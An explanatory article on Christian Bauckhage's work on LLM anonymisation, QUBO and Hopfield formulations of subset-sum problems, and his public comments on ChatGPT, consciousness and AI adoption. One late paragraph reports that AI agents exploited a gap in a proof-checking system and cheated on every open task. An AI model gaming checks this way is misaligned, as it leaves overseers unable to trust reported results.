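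Most scores fell by a few points, but GPT-4o mini fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on RGB, a benchmark in which the model has to combine information from several supplied texts. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, Llama 3.1 improved from 0.70 to 0.78, perhaps because removing the names prevented false associations. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no clear difference, but keeping different names distinct helped. In a test of multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered labels and 0.52 when the tool replaced every name with the same marker.

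Deußer and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are affected more. Qwen2.5-72B's average score fell by 6.9 percentage points, and that of the much weaker Teuken-7B by only 2.3. But Teuken started from an average of about 0.28, against 0.70 for Qwen. As a share of the original score, the drop was 8 per cent for Teuken, 10 per cent for Qwen and between 8 and 11 per cent for the other three models. The evidence that capable models are especially vulnerable is therefore weak. All five models were also well behind the leading ones by 2026.

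The tool also caused some of the loss by replacing words that don't identify anyone. In a question about solar eclipses it replaced "Earth" and "Sun", and in a medical question it replaced three of the four possible answers. A more selective tool would probably reduce accuracy less.

### Quantum computing for machine learning

Auditing also gave Bauckhage's group a problem to tackle with quantum computers. An auditor may need to know which figures in a table add up to a stated total, which is called the subset-sum problem. It is easy with three figures, but each additional figure doubles the number of possible selections, and with 30 there are more than a billion.

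Current adiabatic quantum computers accept problems of one particular form, quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation (QUBO):

minimise xᵀQx, where every entry of x is 0 or 1

Here x is a list of yes-or-no decisions and Q is a square table of numbers that describes the problem. Suppose the figures are 2, 3 and 7, and the total is 9. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 if the corresponding figure belongs to the sum and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error is

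(2x₁ + 3x₂ + 7x₃ − 9)²

and it is zero only for a correct selection. To get Q, one multiplies this out, replaces x₁² by x₁ (0² = 0 and 1² = 1) and likewise for the others, and drops the constant 81, which doesn't affect the choice:

−32x₁ − 45x₂ − 77x₃ + 12x₁x₂ + 28x₁x₃ + 42x₂x₃

The first three coefficients go on the diagonal of Q. Each of the others is split in half between two symmetrical places:

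| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −32 | 6 | 14 |
| x₂ | 6 | −45 | 21 |
| x₃ | 14 | 21 | −77 |

All eight selections can still be checked by hand:

| Selected figures | Sum | xᵀQx |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −32 |
| 3 | 3 | −45 |
| 7 | 7 | −77 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | −65 |
| 2 and 7 | 9 | −81 |
| 3 and 7 | 10 | −80 |
| all three | 12 | −72 |

The lowest value belongs to 2 and 7, the correct answer.

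An ordinary computer can look for the minimum with a Hopfield network, a neural network in which every unit is connected to the others and has the value −1 or +1. With s = 2x − 1, zeros become −1 and ones stay +1. The network has an energy

E(s) = −½ sᵀWs + θᵀs

where W contains the connection strengths and θ a threshold for each unit. If W is −½Q with zeros on the diagonal, and each threshold is half the sum of the corresponding row of Q, then the energy equals xᵀQx apart from a constant. The units switch one after another whenever this lowers the energy.

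The network can get stuck. If it starts with 3 and 7 selected, the value is −80. Adding the 2 raises it to −72, removing the 3 raises it to −77, and removing the 7 raises it to −45. Because any single switch would raise the value, the network stops at a sum of 10. A common remedy is to run the network many times from random starting selections.

An adiabatic quantum computer uses a different method to find the same minimum. It starts in the lowest-energy state of a simple physical system and slowly changes the system until its energy formula matches the problem. If the change is slow enough and nothing disturbs the machine, it stays in the lowest-energy state, and the operator can read the solution from its quantum bits. Bauckhage, Sánchez and Sifa (2020) pointed out in *Problem Solving with Hopfield Networks and Adiabatic Quantum Computing* that Hopfield networks and adiabatic quantum computers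 minimise essentially identical energy functions. Anyone who has set up a problem for a Hopfield network has therefore done most of the preparation for the quantum computer.

Bauckhage's early papers on quantum computing mostly reformulated problems for quantum computers. *Adiabatic Quantum Computing for Binary Clustering* (Bauckhage, Brito and colleagues, 2017) rewrote the task of dividing data into two clusters in a form that "should allow for implementation" on a machine from the Canadian manufacturer D-Wave. *Adiabatic Quantum Computing for Max-Sum Diversification* (Bauckhage, Sifa and Wrobel, 2020) did the same for the task of choosing a subset of items that differ as much as possible from one another, and tested the approach in simulations.

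In *Solving Subset Sum Problems using Quantum Inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2022), Biesner, Gerlach and colleagues applied Hopfield networks to the auditing problem. They ran the networks on graphics processors and reliably found solutions for both artificial and real data. They also ran experiments on real quantum hardware, an adiabatic machine called a quantum annealer. Bauckhage is fourth of five authors, and the last is from the auditing firm PwC. Selected figures may still add up to the right total by coincidence, because 20 figures already allow more than a million selections. An auditor could test this by adding up the same rows in the previous year's column.

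None of this showed an advantage over ordinary computers. The reliable results on real financial data came from conventional hardware, and the simulations showed only that the formulas were correct. Fraunhofer IAIS has its own device for such problems, the IAIS Evo Annealer, which the Lamarr Institute presented in 2022 as a bridging technology that companies could already use.

His newest papers continue the theory. Gerlach, Mücke and Bauckhage (2025), in *Kernel k-Medoids as General Vector Quantization*, compared two methods of choosing a few items from a data set to represent it. The first selects items that are central but different from one another, and the user must decide how much weight to give each aim. The second selects items whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the whole data set. *Hopfield Networks for Vector Quantization* (2020) had already put the second method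 into QUBO form. Gerlach and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the second method is a special case of the first, which gives users a principled way to set the weights they previously had to guess.

In 2026 he and his long-time co-author Rafet Sifa published an open-access textbook, *Quantum Computing from Hopfield Nets* (Bauckhage and Sifa, 2026). It is for computer science students who know some machine learning but are new to quantum computing, and it includes examples in Python.

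## What he has said about AI

Bauckhage has commented on AI in blog posts, interviews, talks and a television programme, mostly for people outside computer science. His most detailed statements concern ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. The Lamarr Institute published five posts by him about it between 27 January and 24 February 2023. He asked the chatbot a few spontaneous questions to see what would happen, and described these trials as playful rather than scientific.

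### Trials with ChatGPT

In his *ChatGPT* post of 27 January, Bauckhage began with Esperanto, an invented language, because he knew that similar models could translate between English and French and wanted to try something less common. ChatGPT told him about the language, translated an English sentence and explained the translation, all correctly as far as he could tell. It reminded him of an overeager student. Most people he knew would say little more about Esperanto than that they had heard of it.

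He did not blame ChatGPT for getting facts wrong, because people also give wrong answers about things they were never taught, and OpenAI had trained the chatbot to hold conversations, not to know everything. But he criticised answers that contradict themselves, because an intelligent person or program would notice the contradiction and avoid it. He expected the next generation of the technology to be much better at this.

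The distinction between factual errors and contradictions is reasonable. A wrong date may only mean that the training data lacked the fact, while a contradiction is a failure of reasoning that a reader can detect without looking anything up. But the excuse for factual errors is too generous in one respect, because a person who doesn't know an answer can admit it, whereas ChatGPT gave false answers as confidently as true ones.

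His *ChatGPT* post of 3 February contains an example of such a contradiction. Bauckhage gave the chatbot a word analogy to complete: elephant is to mouse as big is to what? It answered "tiny". He accepted this, though he thought "small" would be better, since "tiny" means very small and is the opposite of "huge". In its explanation, ChatGPT wrote that a mouse is small compared with an elephant, but also that "small" is not the opposite of "big".

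He then tried a puzzle about a trophy that does not fit in a bag. He had heard something similar in a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and rebuilt it from memory. ChatGPT answered the plain version correctly and briefly. When Bauckhage put the same problem in deliberately awkward words, it got the answer wrong, and when prompted further it made up stories to keep the conversation going. A few days later he tried again with simpler wording. ChatGPT again got the first question right and the second wrong, but it found the problem after he gave it a hint. He asked a last question to see whether it knew it had learned something. It gave a long reply that ended by claiming the trophy and the bag were both too small.

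Bauckhage concluded that ChatGPT was an amazing AI but "not yet very intelligent", because a program can hold a conversation without knowing how the world works. A handful of chats is weak evidence, and people also stumble over twisted questions. The last mistake is stronger evidence than the others because ChatGPT had already given the right explanation, and someone who understood why the trophy did not fit would be unlikely to then call it too small.

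He also wrote that ChatGPT could pass the Turing test. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed calling a machine intelligent if people cannot tell its written conversation from a human's. Bauckhage's trials did not test this, since he knew he was writing to a machine. He had also noticed that its answers were longer than most people's, and a week later he reported that it insisted that it was a computer program, so any judge would know it was a machine. His claim makes more sense as a description of how natural the conversations felt to him.

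### Errors, disruption and what has changed since

By late February 2023, the media were full of complaints about ChatGPT's mistakes. In his *ChatGPT* post of 24 February, Bauckhage wrote that it was valid to observe these shortcomings but "shortsighted" to play down the technology's disruptive potential. His main example was a mistake he had missed himself.

In December 2022 he asked ChatGPT about quantum computing, one of his research subjects. When he requested a diagram, he got something like the caption of one. He asked again and got a Python program that was supposed to compute the logical AND of two quantum bits, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The code looked like an expert's work and impressed him. Two weeks later, while copying it onto a slide for a talk, he reread it and found that it did not compute the AND and that some of its comments were misleading.

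Bauckhage regularly writes such code, but he doubted that students doing homework or amateur investors looking for advice would notice a comparable mistake. This supports his view of disruption, because a system that people believe can change how they work before it is reliable. It also weakens his earlier excuse for factual errors, because although OpenAI may not deserve blame for them, they still harm users who rely on the answers.

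He was confident that researchers could fix the problem. He pointed to a proposal by Stephen Wolfram, a computer scientist and software entrepreneur, to connect language models with programs that draw conclusions from stored knowledge. He added that the Lamarr Institute's work on combining data with knowledge had the same aim. Such systems would need less training data, so smaller companies and public institutions could also build advanced AI. As a director of the institute, he had an interest in this conclusion.

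Nearly four years later, his expectation about contradictions has held. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that is far harder than the example of the trophy and the bag. About 10,000 AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one, had found the solution in 88 hours. A single contradiction can ruin a mathematical proof, and *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) described this proof as computer-checked.

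The proof also partly confirms his expectation about reliability. Learned systems found the argument, and a proof checker that applies fixed logical rules checked it. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such checker. A checker can also have faults. Tim Stockhausen reported that month on *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the AI page of a German engineering news site, that Google DeepMind had set 100 agents to work on mathematical proofs when one of them found a gap in the checking system. Within 27 minutes, agents had cheated on every open task. Other agents exposed the cheating but could not stop it.

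Some of Bauckhage's German colleagues still expect much from the combination he recommended. In *A New Phase, Not a Full Circle*, Müller interviewed Andreas Hotho, a data science professor in Würzburg, who regards hybrid AI as a new phase of the field and still sees gaps in the reasoning of language models.

Bauckhage's hope that smaller organisations would be able to build their own advanced AI has held up worst. Winter (2026), in *AI-Revolution*, gives figures from the new report of AI100, a long-running study of the field. Developing a leading model cost about $5 million in 2021. By 2026 a single training run cost about $500 million, and a few companies in the United States and China dominated the work. Smaller organisations can, however, adapt models that others have released.

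### Whether ChatGPT is conscious

Bauckhage began the discussion of consciousness in his *ChatGPT* post of 10 February by saying that, as a computer scientist, he was not really qualified to say what consciousness is or where it comes from. He then tried to get the chatbot to reveal a sense of self. It used phrases such as "I am" but denied being a person. When he asked in technical language about its internal state, it acknowledged having one that reflected the conversation so far, but still denied having feelings. He asked it to tell him something about itself unrelated to their conversation and got another denial.

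Bauckhage suspected that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to deny being conscious. In the summer of 2022 a Google employee had claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, and OpenAI probably wanted to avoid a similar controversy. If he was right, the denials are very weak evidence, and Bauckhage accepted this. He wrote that he could not conclude from the conversations that ChatGPT was conscious or that it was not. He added that it might even be conscious and hiding the fact so as not to worry him.

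He nevertheless had two arguments against trusting the impression that an AI has a mind. The first is that people are social animals whose brains are so good at recognising other people that they see faces in burnt toast, and for the same reason they tend to attribute thoughts and feelings to anything that converses well. The second is that a model trained on huge amounts of human writing will sound human whether or not it has any experiences.

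Both arguments are good, but they only remove a reason to believe that ChatGPT is conscious. Suppose someone puts the chance at 5 per cent and thinks that a conscious and an unconscious chatbot would have produced the same conversations. After reading them, that person should still say 5 per cent. Yet Bauckhage ended the post convinced that nobody would ever get ChatGPT to reveal itself as a conscious entity, "because it just is not".

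This conclusion needs a further premise, for instance that predicting words can never give rise to experience, and he did not argue for one. In the same post he called it an open question at what point consciousness emerges, and he wanted psychologists and philosophers to investigate it. His conviction therefore seems to come from what he believed about language models before the trials began. It may well be correct, and it concerned the ChatGPT of early 2023, not every future system.

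Some developers are now less certain about their own models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, has said it is highly uncertain whether these models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake. Moral status is not the same as consciousness, but many philosophers think it depends on consciousness.

### AI in companies, offices and universities

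Bauckhage was recommending AI well before ChatGPT. In "Künstliche Intelligenz", a 2018 interview in the Bonn business magazine *Die Wirtschaft*, he said he always told clients it was almost too late to start using AI. He advised small and medium-sized firms to find out what AI could do for them, then quickly plan for the data and skilled staff they would need. The warning was probably too strong, because firms that waited until 2023 could use general language models that hardly anyone had expected in 2018. The warning also came from a scientist whose institute earned much of its income from such clients.

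In the same interview, he said that Germany had no digital companies like Google or Amazon with their masses of data, but that it had a great deal of expert knowledge. He said building this knowledge into AI systems would let people follow the calculations at any time, which matters because doctors and engineers need to know why a computer recommends a therapy or a repair. That is a strong claim, because if a neural network learns from both data and a physical law, its predictions may obey the law while its inner workings remain just as hard to follow.

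His most ambitious hope was that AI might help people understand how relativity and quantum mechanics fit together. He said this on the German-language channel 3sat, in a programme that ML2R (2021) summarised, and added that he saw virtually no progress on the question in a hundred years. The mathematical results of 2026 make his hope more plausible than it seemed at the time, but physicists would still need observations to tell a correct theory from one that is only consistent.

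The slides of a later talk on AI in administration, *KI in der Verwaltung !?!*, are undated but list a model from 2025. Bauckhage conceded that ChatGPT wasn't so great after all, but said GPT-4, o3 and DeepSeek were much better. He told his audience not to treat such systems as encyclopaedias or search engines, since their knowledge is statistical rather than factual. In his view, language models are disruptive because they can solve problems they weren't specifically trained to solve, and office workers should get used to them as tools.

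In one of his examples, a business text states that a company raised capital in March 2020 by issuing 5,000 new shares. After an unrelated passage about the smartphone market, it states that the company's equity did not increase that year. The model found the contradiction and explained it. This skill is useful to an auditor, though finding a contradiction in someone else's text is easier than avoiding one when writing a long answer.

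The talk ended with a forecast from 2016 that ran to 2030 and used the numbers of synapses in a bee, a mouse, a cat and a human as milestones. Bauckhage added that we would see incredible things. He was right about the pace, but his own figures are a reason to doubt that size is the right measure. In those figures, DeepSeek V3 has little more than a third of GPT-4's size and a seventh of its training computation, yet he named both among the models that were much better than ChatGPT.

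In his September 2025 interview with the University of Bonn about the AI Think Tank, Bauckhage said he was "definitely in the optimistic camp", provided that people use AI cleverly. The think tank recommended that the university permit AI in research and teaching, and that staff and students first try it out in secure "sandbox" systems that pass no data to outsiders. It also saw great potential in the administration, where AI can fill in and check forms, reducing the workload of the remaining staff as many colleagues retire.

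Exams are harder to adapt. Bauckhage recalled that when ChatGPT came out, he gave it some of his exercise questions, and it solved even mathematically very difficult ones astonishingly well. This account is much more favourable than his posts from early 2023, perhaps because standard exercises resemble the training texts more closely than a puzzle in twisted wording does. He concluded that the university could not repeat its online written exams from 2022. The Think Tank agreed that it would have to discuss new curricula and forms of examination, but he did not say what these should look like.

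He also wanted students to learn how to check results, because AI can produce false statements that sound plausible. His experience with the quantum program suggests this is difficult. He found the mistake because he could have written the code himself, so students will need to master much of the old material before they can check AI's work on it.

Bauckhage told people who felt unsettled by AI that nobody needs to become an expert, and compared it to the smartphone, which people now use without thinking. The comparison fits AI's ease of use better than the need to check it. Daniel Sonntag, a scientific director at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, is more worried. In an interview at a conference in Bremen, which Müller published in *We're Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards*, he warned that highly capable systems were coming into use before society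 could establish safeguards and meaningful oversight. The two men were answering different questions, since Bauckhage was speaking about a university that can choose its own systems and train its staff.

### European independence and the risks of advanced AI

Bauckhage took part in a panel discussion on Europe's digital sovereignty on 14 January 2025. The Lamarr Institute's *Prof. Dr. Christian Bauckhage at Academy of International Affairs NRW* (2025) reports that the experts stressed robust regulation and less reliance on non-European technology, but attributes no remark to him personally.

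In his slides on administration, Bauckhage describes the leading models as proprietary and recommends open ones for data security, including the German model Teuken 7B. An organisation can run an open model on its own computers, so it need not send confidential documents elsewhere. But Teuken was by far the weakest of the five models in the anonymisation tests he co-authored. The stronger open models come mostly from China and the United States, and according to Winter, anyone who builds on them still depends on their developers' decisions and future releases. Lucie Flek, Bauckhage's colleague at the Lamarr Institute, therefore wants Europe to work on its own large models and build the computing capacity jointly.

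The sources consulted contain no statement by Bauckhage on superintelligence, loss of human control over AI, specific AI laws or open letters about AI risk. The Science Media Center invited other experts to its press briefings on these and related subjects: *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023), *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025) and *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026). His co-author Kristian Kersting spoke at the first and third. Bauckhage is optimistic about AI in offices and lecture halls, but his views on these larger risks cannot be inferred from that.
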